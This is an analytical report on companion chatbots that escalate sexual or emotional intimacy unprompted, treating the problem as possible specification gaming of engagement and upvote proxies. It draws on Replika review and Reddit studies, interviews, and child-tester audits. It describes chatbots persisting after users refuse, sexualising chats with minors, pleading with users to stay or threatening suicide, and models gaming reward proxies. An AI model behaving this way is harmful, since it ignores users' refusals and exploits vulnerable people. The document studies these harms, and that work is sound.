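# Companion chatbots that escalate intimacy unprompted as a specification gaming problem

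## Companion chatbots and what counts as unprompted escalation

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that people use as a friend, partner or confidant rather than mainly as a tool for tasks. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, such as Luka's Replika, where users shape a digital companion over time, and Character.AI, where users write and share characters. Other people treat a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude as a companion, so Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". Since Replika's launch in 2017, users have complained of companions that, unprompted, made sexual advances, declared love or pleaded with them to stay.

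*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports one such case, drawn from interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with chatbots. A 21-year-old Character.AI user recalled typing out a scene in which she and her companion were having dinner. The chatbot answered, "I cannot control myself. You look delicious." She told it to stop. It apologized, then went back to what she called "the same weird stuff". The evidence is her recollection rather than a log of the chat, and even a log would not show which part of the system had produced the line.

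### The parts of a companion chatbot

What the user meets as a single character is several pieces of software, and an advance can enter through almost any of them.

A companion chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller body of text closer to what the product needs. Replika says in a company blog post on safety that its training data included more than 100 million dialogues, at first from open web sources and later from user feedback as well. Chai Research, which runs a chat app with millions of users, used fiction instead. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning an open model called GPT-J on novels and other literature because standard conversational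 data had made its replies bland. At both stages, a model can learn to make advances by imitating its training text, since a scene in a novel where two characters dine alone usually leads to intimacy.

Developers next use preference tuning to push the model towards replies that people rate or choose more highly. The fullest public account is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta staff took Llama 3.1 through 15 versions for character chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. A reward model, which predicts such choices, then scored new replies, and reinforcement learning shifted the chat model towards higher scores. Chai's engineers instead used best-of-N selection, which leaves the chat model unchanged. The model drafts four replies, and the user sees the one that a reward model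 scores highest. If flirtation raises the score, either method will produce more of it.

Selection can only pick from what the model drafts, though. Suppose one draft in twenty contains an advance and the reward model always scores such drafts highest. With a single draft per turn, 5% of replies contain an advance. With four independent drafts, about 19% do (1 − 0.95⁴), and with sixteen, which Chai also tried, about 56%. A model that never drafted an advance would never send one, however highly the reward model scored them. Reinforcement learning is less constrained because it changes what the model drafts.

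Before each reply, the software also gives the model some text. In Meta's system, this is a general system prompt, the instructions for the character (a persona prompt) and the conversation so far. A persona prompt for a jealous lover will tend to produce replies that express jealous love, and preference tuning can strengthen that effect. Meta's annotators mildly challenged characters to see whether they kept to their instructions, and the share of replies that broke them fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the versions Nie and colleagues report. This helps users who want a consistent character, but it may not help a user who is trying to talk a possessive character out of its possessiveness.

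The conversation history also matters because models copy the style of earlier turns. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not favour them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They traced the rise to emojis already present in the histories. One flirtatious turn can therefore make the next more likely even if flirtation is never rewarded, and a refused advance normally stays in the history used to generate the next reply. Many apps add a longer memory, which carries details, and perhaps the premise of a romantic relationship, from one session to another.

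Replika also filters messages, using classifiers that tag each one as safe, unsafe, romantic, insulting or about self-harm. The app chooses its answer partly by the user's relationship setting. A filter can let through an advance that another part of the system generated, for instance when the software treats romantic talk as acceptable for a user who chose "friend".

Some messages don't require a language model. Replika's staff write scripted replies for sensitive subjects, and any company can write a script that flirts or sells. Push notifications reach people who have closed the app. Another of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, visiting her boyfriend's city, got notifications from her Character.AI companion asking why she was with someone else. Images are another route, since Meta trained its model to decide when to send a picture without a request from the user.

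### What makes an escalation unprompted

Unprompted escalation is a chatbot turn that raises sexual, romantic or emotional intensity above what the user has invited by words, settings or earlier conduct. "Unprompted" means unprompted by the user, so a turn still counts if the chatbot's persona prompt includes an instruction to escalate.

Whether an escalation is unprompted depends first on who raised the intensity. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, sorting harmful Replika exchanges into those the AI began and those the human began. The second criterion is whether anything invited the change, and the user's settings count as much as their words. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) quotes a Replika reviewer who had picked the "brother" option to prevent advances and got them anyway. The third is what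 happened after a refusal. A refusal withdraws any earlier invitation, so a message that would have been welcome an hour before counts as an escalation until the user takes the subject up again. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees told her companion that she disliked how it steered every topic towards sex. It replied that their relationship had reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

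Starting to escalate intimacy and persisting after a refusal are separate faults, and researchers can measure each one. The initiation rate is the share of conversations in which the chatbot is the first to raise the level of intimacy. The persistence rate is the share of refusals after which it tries again within a set number of turns.

Other definitions depend more on the user's reaction. Zhang and colleagues mostly recognise sexual misconduct by the user's expressed discomfort, refusal or request to stop. Namvarpour and colleagues look for unwanted sexual behaviour that leaves a person offended, humiliated or intimidated. Both definitions suit the study of harm, but they can miss advances when used to measure what a chatbot does, because a user who dislikes an advance and closes the app leaves no objection in the log.

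Role-play that the user asked for, even explicit role-play, is not unprompted escalation. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees chose the app Kindroid because it would make explicit images, and a chatbot that gave him those images would not be escalating. But a request covers only the scene requested and what plainly goes with it. The woman typing about dinner had asked only for dinner. A Replika reviewer who had paid for the "Romantic Partner" setting complained that the companion then "assaults" in role-play, which goes beyond a request for romance.

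It is harder to judge whether a user's choice of character counts as a prompt. Another user had written the Character.AI companion in the dinner scene, basing him on a character from a book she did not know. She took him for a gentleman, though a reader of the book might have expected trouble. A fair rule would count only what the app had told her about the character before she started.

Warmth that the user returns is also different from unprompted escalation, but one conversation can contain both. A woman in the same study was using a general assistant for an essay, and it ended the text by thanking its "human partner". She asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. On the definition above, the thank-you was an unprompted escalation, but the romance that followed her yes was not. Calling something an unprompted escalation does not settle whether it did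 harm. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), young adults in such relationships reported better wellbeing but also said the relationship was like a drug they could not quit.

The intensity need not be sexual. A student told ChatGPT, his companion at the time, that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. ChatGPT's reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it altogether once his life improved. This message is clingy, meaning that it claims need, jealousy or hurt, or presses the user to stay or return. It is also unprompted escalation, because the student's small talk hadn't invited anything so intense. Asking "how did the exam go?" would be neither clingy nor an escalation.

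### Specification gaming, and whose intention it misses

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title phrase as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which had done its job well.

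Developers of companion chatbots can easily make the same mistake. They can't train directly on what is good for a user, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as conversation length or the share of users who come back after a week. An advance that lengthens the conversation but leaves the user worse off looks much like the upturned block.

The comparison depends on whose intention is meant. An advance that a user has refused fails that user, but users want different things from the same app and did not write its objective. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by the designer's intention, and designers' goals also differ. Replika's stated goal is a supportive and helpful companion that people can rely on for comfort, and an advance towards someone who chose "brother" misses it. Nie and colleagues define their goal as broader and deeper engagement with a product they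 describe as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being. An advance that raised engagement would meet the engagement goal but might not serve those purposes. There is no agreed standard outside the companies either, and the researchers and company staff at the workshop behind Linthicum's report disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster.

If a chatbot is meant to sell subscriptions and its advances do so, it is doing what its owner wanted at the user's expense. That is a conflict of interest rather than specification gaming. But gaming can also hurt the firm. When the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot went live, its replies scored higher on the reward model than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, while depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Because training had raised the reward score but made the replies less engaging, this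 was specification gaming even by a purely commercial standard.

The aim a firm states to its users is the most workable standard for judging its chatbot, because outsiders can read it and hold the product to it. If the firm's real aim was different, calling the chatbot's behavior "specification gaming" is too generous to the firm.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is that the chatbot is gaming a proxy, such as a continuation label, which in the simplest version Irvine and colleagues tried marks a reply as good if the user sends any message after it. Meta's engineers tracked a similar signal, whether the user carried on within ten minutes. A user who writes "Stop. Don't do that" has sent another message, so the refused advance is recorded as a success. If this is the cause, advances should become more common as optimisation gets stronger, through more reward data,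 more drafts or longer training. The rate should also shift when developers change the label, say to one that penalises replies users ask to regenerate. Growth alone would not show that the reward is the cause, because Meta's emojis multiplied during training although the reward model could not see them. Chai's live tests varied both the label and the amount of data, which is the right design, but they measured conversation length, regenerated replies and retention, so someone would have to repeat them and count advances.

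Another possibility is that the firm intended the advances as a way to make money. If so, they should appear when a paid romantic tier launches, cluster just before a payment screen and ease off once the user has paid. Some reports fit this pattern. Of the 800 reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, 93 described romantic or sexual openings that led to a subscription offer. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees noticed that quarrels with her companion used up her free daily messages. But some Replika customers who had already paid for a "sibling" or "mentor" setting still reported advances, which a simple sales motive does not explain. Timing is also weak evidence of intent, since a firm may start charging for flirtation after noticing that users respond to it.

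Someone may have instructed the model to escalate intimacy, in a persona prompt or a script. This is the easiest explanation to test. If it is correct, changing the text without changing the model should stop the behaviour. On a platform where many characters share the same model, the behaviour should also vary sharply between characters. A model that follows an instruction to flirt is not exploiting a gap in its objective, so this would not be specification gaming, although the person who wrote the instruction may have specified the task badly.

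The remaining possible explanation is imitation. Romantic fiction builds towards intimacy, and characters who refuse an advance early in the story often give in later. A model trained on enough of it could learn to make advances, and to persist after refusal, before any reward-based training. If so, the behaviour should be present before preference tuning begins and should change when developers change the fine-tuning text.

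These causes can combine, and in best-of-N selection two of them must, because the drafts have to contain advances, which imitation can supply, and the reward model has to prefer them. A persona prompt can also bring out a habit that preference tuning created, so training may still be a cause even if the advances stop when the prompt is removed. Testing for imitation with a model that has had no preference tuning can mislead too. For each new version, Meta's engineers generated replies to recent user conversations, kept the ones the reward model scored highest, and used them as fine-tuning text. From the second round on, even a model with no preference tuning of its own had learned from replies that an earlier reward model chose. Only the original language model, or one fine-tuned purely on outside text, can show what imitation alone produces.

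## Replika: user complaints and product changes, 2017 to 2023

In the six years after Replika's launch in 2017, Luka changed the language model, the paid features and the filters. These changes make a rough natural experiment, since outsiders can compare users' complaints of unwanted advances before and after each one. A jump in complaints when users' ratings began to shape the model would point to a gamed proxy, while a jump when Luka began to sell erotic pictures would point to a sales motive. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurately the complaints reflect what the chatbot did.

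### Complaints on Google Play

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews posted on the US Google Play store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped reviews shorter than six tokens (words or pieces of words), which contained too little information to use, and those longer than 68, to save money on language model processing. A sentiment classifier identified 35,105 of the remaining reviews as negative, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Two people read all 1,040 and excluded 240, leaving 800.

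The true number of complaints is probably higher. Nobody read the roughly 34,000 reviews that the model did not flag, apart from a test sample of 500. The length limit removed the longest reviews, which were the most likely to describe an incident in detail, and the sentiment filter would have removed a glowing review that briefly mentioned an advance.

The researchers then sorted the 800 by what had happened. One review could fall under several headings.

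| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that went on after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos of the user | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances that led to a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Advances despite downvotes, "stop" or a relationship setting | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
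| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Persistence is even more prominent among the 483 reviews that gave any detail, at 37%. One reviewer said the companion tried to have sex with them after they had said no several times. Another had told it they were in a relationship, and it answered that it would tie them up. (Namvarpour and colleagues reworded the reviews so that nobody could trace them through a search engine.)

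The reviews show that Replika sometimes persisted after users refused, and that this was one of the things users minded most. The 37% figure does not measure how often it persisted, because that calculation would also need the refusals that succeeded, and a user whose companion backed off when told to has little reason to post a complaint.

The 85 reviews about failed controls describe users who had followed the app's instructions. One had downvoted all of the companion's attempts to start a relationship, but the attempts continued. Others typed "stop" and the companion carried on. One reviewer who wanted only a friend received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend. Paying for the "sibling" or "mentor" setting did not always help either.

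Some of these failures may have come from the interface design. In Vice's *'My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me'* (2023), a user named L.C. Kent said he hadn't known he could type a direct command to make the companion stop. He had told it in ordinary words that he was uncomfortable, and thought he was teaching it, but the software apparently did not treat his objection as a command. Its messages got worse, and he deleted the app.

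Vice's reporter also tried the app for about a month. On a free account, with the relationship set to "friend" by default, the companion flirted aggressively and asked several times for romantic role-play, including a "hug with a happy ending". This is one person's experience with one companion, but it shows that these advances can happen on the "friend" setting. Readers usually can't tell from the reviews which setting the user had chosen.

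The 79 reviews of early advances are harder to attribute to the user's behavior. One reviewer reported an advance after five minutes of chatting. Another said that in the seventh message, the companion claimed to have missed them and offered blurred lingerie pictures. Users had little time to invite these advances, so most of the 79 cases probably meet the definition of unprompted escalation. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, and some reviewers said that sexual role-play continued after they told the companion they were under age.

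### Screenshots on Reddit

Zhang and colleagues downloaded six years of posts, ending in March 2023, from r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for the app's users. Screenshots of conversations in these posts are closer to logs than reviews are, because they preserve the words both sides typed. Software extracted the text from the images and identified the speakers by their side of the screen, producing 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

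Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest. Its agreement with the researchers was only fair (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The combined coding found 1,678 cases of sexual misconduct, which made up 16.3% of the harmful instances and 4.7% of all the excerpts.

The 1,678 cases include advances on unwilling users, sexual conversations involving minors, and replies that made light of unethical sexual practices. In a typical advance from the paper, the companion narrates grabbing the user by the hair and kissing them. The user writes "STOP", and the companion asks whether it should stop.

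Clingy messages appear in the same data, though less often. Zhang and colleagues classified 639 excerpts as "control", which includes lines such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me". They classified another 365 as "manipulation", which covers guilt, displays of jealousy over human relationships and appeals to buy things in the app. Both categories also include other kinds of messages, so these counts are at best an upper limit on the number of clingy ones.

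The paper's most useful idea for this question is a grid of four roles, based on who started the harmful behaviour and whether the AI took part directly.

| | AI takes part directly | AI encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| AI started it | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| User started it | Facilitator | Enabler |

A chatbot is a perpetrator if it makes an unwanted sexual advance, and a facilitator if it joins in an abusive scene that the user started. A facilitator's behaviour may be harmful without being unprompted. Zhang and colleagues give no counts for the four roles or the two rows, so the paper does not show how many of the 1,678 cases the chatbot began.

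The screenshots show the speakers in order, so someone could use them to make a partial count of the chatbot's unprompted advances. The count would be partial because users chose where each screenshot began and may have left out their own earlier flirting. Users also tend to post striking exchanges. Some gave their companions imaginary knives and guns to see what would happen, and many on the forum had sought out erotic role-play and enjoyed it.

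Both studies therefore show that unwanted advances happened, with examples in hundreds of reviews and probably hundreds of screenshots. Neither shows how common they were. By 2021 Replika's users and companions were exchanging more than 10 million messages a day, and a sample of complaints, however large, can't be used to calculate what share of those messages were unwanted advances.

### What the ratings trained

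Users could give each Replika message a thumbs up or thumbs down. Many thought these buttons trained their own companion, but an engineer's slides describe something different.

In a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Denis Fedorenko explained how Replika replaced GPT-3, which it had rented from OpenAI, with its own model. His team took GPT-2, a smaller and older OpenAI model that anyone could download, and fine-tuned it on Twitter conversations. They judged each version by the share of upvotes among the ratings its replies received. To raise that share, they trained the new model on past GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. The share of upvotes, which the slides call the "target metric", was a proxy that the company optimised for directly.

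The training procedure on the slides may explain why downvotes seemed to do nothing. It removed downvoted replies from the training data but didn't train the model to avoid similar ones. Even if it had, users would have seen the effect only in the next version of the model, and it would have applied to everyone, not just the person who downvoted. Replika later wrote, less specifically, that ratings and "offensive" labels help to fine-tune the model, so the company may have made better use of downvotes afterwards.

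Training on upvotes could also have led the model to make advances to people who did not want them. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, said around February 2023 that perhaps 40% of users wanted a romantic partner (*Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast). Suppose four in five flirtatious replies went to these users, who upvoted 95% of the ones they rated, and everyone else upvoted 20%. Flirtation would then have an upvote share of 80% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the average reply scored 78%, flirtation would become more common in the training data, even though most of the people who hadn't wanted it disliked it.

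The numbers in that example are invented, and the example leaves out context, which a good model would use to learn to flirt only with users who flirt back. Replika's model had little context, however, because Fedorenko's team limited its input to about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, to save computing time. Unless another part of the app carried the information over, a user's remark that they had a boyfriend would have dropped out of the model's input within a few exchanges.

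Forgetting may also explain some of the persistence. One reviewer said at the start that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but got a sexual message on the second day. Forgetting cannot explain why a companion carried on immediately after "no", when the refusal was the most recent text in the model's input.

According to Fedorenko's slides, the model drafted 10 candidates for every reply. If one draft in twenty contained an advance and the app chose one whenever it was available, about 40% of replies would contain an advance. The slides don't explain how the app chose among the ten, so whether it favoured advances is unknown.

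There is good evidence that training on ratings changed Replika in ways the company had not intended, but it concerns traits other than the chatbot's advances. When the podcast's host remarked that Replika's messages were very short, Kuyda blamed "training on our own users' feedback a little bit too much" and said users liked "shorter, sweeter messages". Replika similarly acknowledged in its blog post that upvotes can make the model favour likability over accuracy and agree too readily with users. Both are small, clear cases of specification gaming. They show that ratings could change the model's behaviour, which must be true if upvotes explain the advances.

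The complaints don't show that the ratings rewarded advances. A model that has learned to agree with everyone should back down when someone says no, but users complained that Replika persisted. Luka has the upvote figures for flirtatious replies, broken down by user, but has not published them. When an interviewer asked Kuyda whether data from erotic use was changing the companion for other people, she talked instead about how hard it is for one app to serve too many purposes.

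### Product changes and the rise in complaints

Namvarpour and colleagues plotted the share of each month's reviews in which users complained of sexual harassment and compared it with the changes Luka had made. The last event in the table comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Date | Change to Replika | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| March and June 2020 | GPT-2, then GPT-3, begins to generate replies | Rise |
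| January to August 2021 | Replika drops GPT-3 and moves to its own GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback | Rise |
| September 2022 | Companions send selfies, with erotic ones from female avatars | Surge |
| December 2022 | Male avatars send erotic selfies too | Peak, 2.97% of reviews |
| February 2023 | Luka removes erotic role-play after an order from Italy's regulator | Sharp fall |
| About March 2023 | Luka restores it for selected users | No figure given |

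The study's text dates the peak to December 2023, but the reviews stop in October of that year. The study also places the peak just before the press took up the story and at the same time as the selfies for male avatars, which both point to December 2022. The correction matters because Vice's article appeared in January 2023, and if the peak came first, publicity cannot have caused it.

The first rise in complaints came when language models replaced scripts. When Replika launched, according to Kuyda, about 90% of the product was scripts and software that chose from prewritten replies. By early 2023, about 90% was generated. A generated reply can contain an advance that nobody at the company wrote or approved, so the rise is what the imitation explanation predicts. But Replika also drew some complaints in its scripted years, when people had written most of its messages. The pandemic also brought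 many new users in 2020, and newcomers may complain about different things.

The second rise in complaints is the best evidence for the upvote explanation because it came as Replika moved to a model trained on upvoted replies. Vice reported in January 2023 that users had been complaining of unwanted sexual pursuit for almost two years, which would put the start in early 2021, just after Replika stopped using GPT-3.

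When Replika stopped renting GPT-3, it also no longer had to follow OpenAI's terms of use, a requirement that Fedorenko's slides list among the drawbacks of renting the model. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* suggests that OpenAI's limits on sexual content may have been one reason for leaving. Even if the new model had no greater tendency to flirt, it would have sent more advances without those limits. Replika changed the training and escaped the restrictions at the same time, so the timing cannot separate their effects.

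In late 2022, Replika introduced selfies and a new kind of advertising. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes social media ads that promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". The ads could have increased complaints through the features they sold or the people they attracted. They may also have reduced complaints if they drew in users who wanted what others were complaining about.

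### The Italian order and the removal of erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Decoder reports that the grounds included the lack of any real age check. Users gave only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account, so a child could end up in a sexual chat. That month, Replika's companions also stopped responding to erotic messages, and some users found the new filter blocked affectionate talk that was not erotic.

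Accounts differ on why Luka did this. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shutdown to users' outrage at the advances. *Hot Bot Turns Cold* says the shutdown followed a notice that Luka had broken European Union transparency rules. Kuyda denied any link with the Italian order and said the company had been preparing the filters since long before it. "No one pressured us", she told the podcast. She said Luka added the filters because generative models had become too capable for the company to keep them both unfiltered and safe.

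Complaints then fell sharply. All four explanations predict this fall, because a filter on sexual content blocks advances whether the model learned them from novels, from upvotes or from instructions. The fall therefore doesn't show that the erotic feature caused the advances.

Luka also changed Replika's model and training in the same weeks. Kuyda said the company was moving free users to a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and later to one with 20 billion, and offering subscribers one with 175 billion. The old model had at most 1.5 billion. She also said Luka had corrected the overtraining on user feedback that had made replies short. If upvotes had been teaching the model to flirt, this correction might have reduced the advances even without a filter.

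The fall could also be partly due to a rise in other reviews, because Namvarpour and colleagues measured complaints as a share of all reviews. The removal of role-play angered many paying users. Kuyda recalled that users posted "tons of one-star reviews" when Luka once removed a much smaller feature, custom profile pictures, and she compared that outcry to the one in February. If 30 of 1,000 reviews complain of harassment one month, and the next month brings the same number of each plus 1,000 angry reviews about the lost role-play, the share of harassment complaints falls from 3% to 1.5%.

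About a month later, Luka gave erotic role-play back to selected users. The users most eager to have the feature back were the least likely to call the chatbot's advances harassment, so a low number of complaints after March 2023 would be weak evidence about whether those advances had returned. *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reports that by July Luka had also launched Blush, a separate app for romantic and sexual chat. Luka claimed at the time that Replika had 2 million active users, of whom 500,000 paid.

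Italy later fined the company for failing to enforce rules protecting users' privacy, according to BroBible's *'Emotional Companion' AI Chatbot Accused Of Sexually Harassing Users, Including Minors*. The reported grounds for the fine and the original order do not address what caused the advances. A regulator can object that children might have access to a sexual chatbot, and still not ask whether its owner, its training data or its ratings made it sexual.

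### What the paywalled selfies show

The selfies are the strongest evidence on the question for at least one kind of advance. Reviewers repeatedly describe the companion sending a blurred picture that is recognisably a nude or a body in underwear, after which the app offers a subscription. Vice reported that one user had traced the pictures to a database of stock illustrations sorted by skin colour and pose, which explains why they never showed the companion's face.

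A language model cannot produce these blurred pictures and the attached offer by itself, however it was trained. Somebody at Luka had to obtain the pictures, decide to blur them for free users and attach the offer. The features and the advertising arrived in the same period, and romance required the $69.99 Pro subscription. A sales motive is by far the best explanation for these pictures, and calling them specification gaming would be a mistake.

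Kuyda's account is hard to reconcile with this. "We never built any functionality around that", she said of sexual use, and she described users taking a friendly companion in a direction the company had not planned. It may well have started that way. She dates the sexual use to around 2018, before Luka charged for the app, and says the company first tried to prevent it, then relented after hearing from disabled and bereaved users. But by late 2022 Luka was selling erotic pictures and advertising them. Kuyda also said the removal had cost the company a small part of its revenue.

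It is less certain that anyone told the companion to flirt so that users would pay, because the app could have produced the same pattern without that instruction. Replika's classifiers tag some messages as "romantic", for example, and one reviewer who tried to discuss a sexual problem found the subject closed to free users. If the model drafted a flirtatious message for any reason, the software would classify it as romantic, check whether the user had paid, and show an offer if not. Users would then experience the flirtation as a way to get them to pay, even though it came from the training and the sales team had added only the paywall. In that case, Luka would have had a reason not to fix the flirtation, which is less serious than having ordered it.

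A sales motive also leaves much of the rest unexplained. The complaints began years before the selfies, and some customers still got unwanted advances after they had paid. It also seems unprofitable to keep pursuing users who have said no several times and are likely to leave one-star reviews. Imitation of the training text, a very short memory and ratings from users who enjoyed romance could each produce such behaviour, and the public record doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between them confidently. The 2021 rise in complaints gives some support to the ratings explanation, but OpenAI's restrictions ended at the same time, which could also explain the rise.

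Luka could probably settle much of this from its own records. It tags every message by type, knows each user's relationship setting and logs votes. It could use this data to measure how often the companion initiated romance with users who had chosen "friend", before and after each new model, and whether those messages received more upvotes than surrounding messages.

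## Reports and tests from other apps since 2024

Some likely causes of Replika's advances were particular to Replika, such as the selfies it sold and a model whose input held only about 75 words. According to interviews with users, tests by adults posing as children, and lawsuits, several apps without these features behave the same way, which suggests that the features are not the whole explanation. The sources have different weaknesses, and none gives an initiation rate or a persistence rate.

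### Interviews with 16 young adults

Chen and Hiniker, of the University of Washington, interviewed their 16 participants in the spring and summer of 2026. All had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. They came from seven countries and between them used 14 apps and assistants, including Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude. Thirteen also shared text from their chats. Twelve of them chose screenshots of key moments, such as the start of the relationship or a tense conversation, and one shared the full log.

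The study contains some of the chatbots' own words, but users chose nearly all of the excerpts, and many of the most striking cases come from the interviews. The woman whose Character.AI companion sent jealous notifications while she visited her boyfriend shared no excerpts, so her memory is the only source for the notifications.

Chen and Hiniker sort the chatbots' behaviour into three groups. The first, manufactured intimacy, includes intensifying the relationship, agreeing with everything the user says and claiming to be real. A 22-year-old man said his ChatGPT companion had started flirting before they were a couple. In one scene he had put the two of them in separate rooms for the night, but the companion came in, said "I want to sleep beside you" and got into his bed. This is one of the study's clearest cases of unprompted escalation because his set-up had specified the opposite.

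The second group, fostered co-dependency, covers behaviour that makes users feel responsible for the companion or reluctant to leave it. Some of this behaviour is clingy, as when one woman said good morning to her companion and told him she loved him, and he repeatedly asked whether she meant it. But the group also includes much milder behaviour, such as offering to listen or ending each reply with a question. When a Replika user said she would rather go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, then reminded her that it was always there. Counting every message in this group as clingy would greatly overstate the number of clingy messages.

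The third group, violated boundaries, includes the dinner scene in which a Character.AI companion apologised for an advance and then repeated it. The same woman later tried to break up with that companion because he had become possessive and told her what not to wear to a party. He begged her to stay and threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her, and she has been afraid to try another such relationship since.

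The threat seems to have driven a customer away from the industry, so it would be a strange result of training for long-term retention. Training on a continuation label could still have encouraged it, because a frightened user is likely to send at least one more message. Another possible explanation is that the user who created the character had based him on a book character with a mental illness.

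Another woman's companion, on an app called BIMOBIMO, would angrily block her during arguments until she won him back. Making up took many messages, so she reached her free daily limit and had to pay to continue. Chen and Hiniker present this as a possible way to make money from relationships. It may be, but any long conversation would reach the same limit. If the company designed the quarrels to sell messages, they should be rarer among users who have already paid for unlimited messages, but the study has no data on that.

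### Romance with general assistants

Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general assistant rather than a companion app. Two of the six described the assistant making the first romantic move: the man whose ChatGPT companion ignored the separate bedrooms, and the woman whose assistant thanked its "human partner" at the end of an essay. (She used both Claude and Gemini, and the study doesn't specify which one wrote it.) Another of the six was the student whose ChatGPT companion expressed worry that he would stop talking to it.

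These cases weaken the sales explanation, at least the version that fits Replika's blurred pictures, because nobody in them described a paywall after the advance. Imitation fits the bedroom scene better, because the user had already started a domestic story about two characters, and such stories often turn romantic. It fits the essay less well, since acknowledgements do not usually lead to a relationship. Preference tuning could have contributed to all three cases by rewarding warmth.

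The six cases can't be used to estimate how often assistants do this, because Chen and Hiniker specifically recruited people who had been in a romance with a chatbot. They found some through Reddit and Discord, and approached some who had already written publicly about their relationships. Someone who ignored an odd line at the end of an essay and never thought of it again would not be in the study.

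Some participants welcomed the escalation. The woman with the essay said yes, and her relationship was continuing when she took part. The man with the ChatGPT companion sent it photographs of his bad staff meals, and he was "deeply moved" when it answered that it wished it could cook for him. Both cases should be included in a count of unprompted escalations, even though neither would appear in a count of complaints.

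### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for the interface patterns they found, which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. The idea extends older research on deceptive design, such as pop-ups worded to make people feel guilty for declining an offer. It explains why a quarrel or a plea can work on someone who knows that the companion is software. People are used to comforting a hurt partner and making up after a fight, and they do the same with a chatbot.

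The term "deceptive pattern" is less useful for working out the cause. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but they spoke to users and read chats, and did not examine how any company trained or instructed its chatbot. Designers normally choose deceptive patterns, whereas specification gaming is unintended, and the wording of a plea to stay would not show which it was. The suicide threat also fits the definition awkwardly, because it is hard to see how frightening a user away served the product.

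### Testers who posed as children

Testers can choose what to type and save every reply, so they don't have to rely on what users remember and choose to share, as interviewers do. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes in detail a test of Character.AI that the advocacy group ran with the Heat Initiative.

Adult researchers opened five accounts for fictional children aged 12 to 15. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the minimum. For each child they chose ten characters that matched the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five minutes. They then picked 26 characters for further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours they recorded 669 harmful replies.

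| Type of harmful reply | Replies | Share of the 669 |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

Only the first two rows are relevant here, but both are broad. The grooming category includes flirting, excessive praise and telling the child that the relationship was special. The manipulation category includes clingy complaints about being left alone, but also claims to be human.

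The counts also do not separate advances that the chatbot began from those the tester invited. ParentsTogether Action says that researchers raised sensitive subjects in some conversations and the characters raised them in others. In one published conversation, a character playing an adult teacher mentioned romantic feelings first. In another, the tester proposed taking the relationship further. Because every harmful reply counts separately, a long exchange that the tester started could add many to the total.

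Who first raised the intimacy matters a great deal for finding the cause, though it hardly matters for judging whether the product was safe for children, since an adult character should refuse even if the child suggests romance. A chatbot that goes along with a tester's suggestion may just be too agreeable, while one that makes the suggestion itself must have picked up the habit from its training or instructions. ParentsTogether Action has put its full transcripts online, so other researchers could mark who first raised the intimacy in each conversation.

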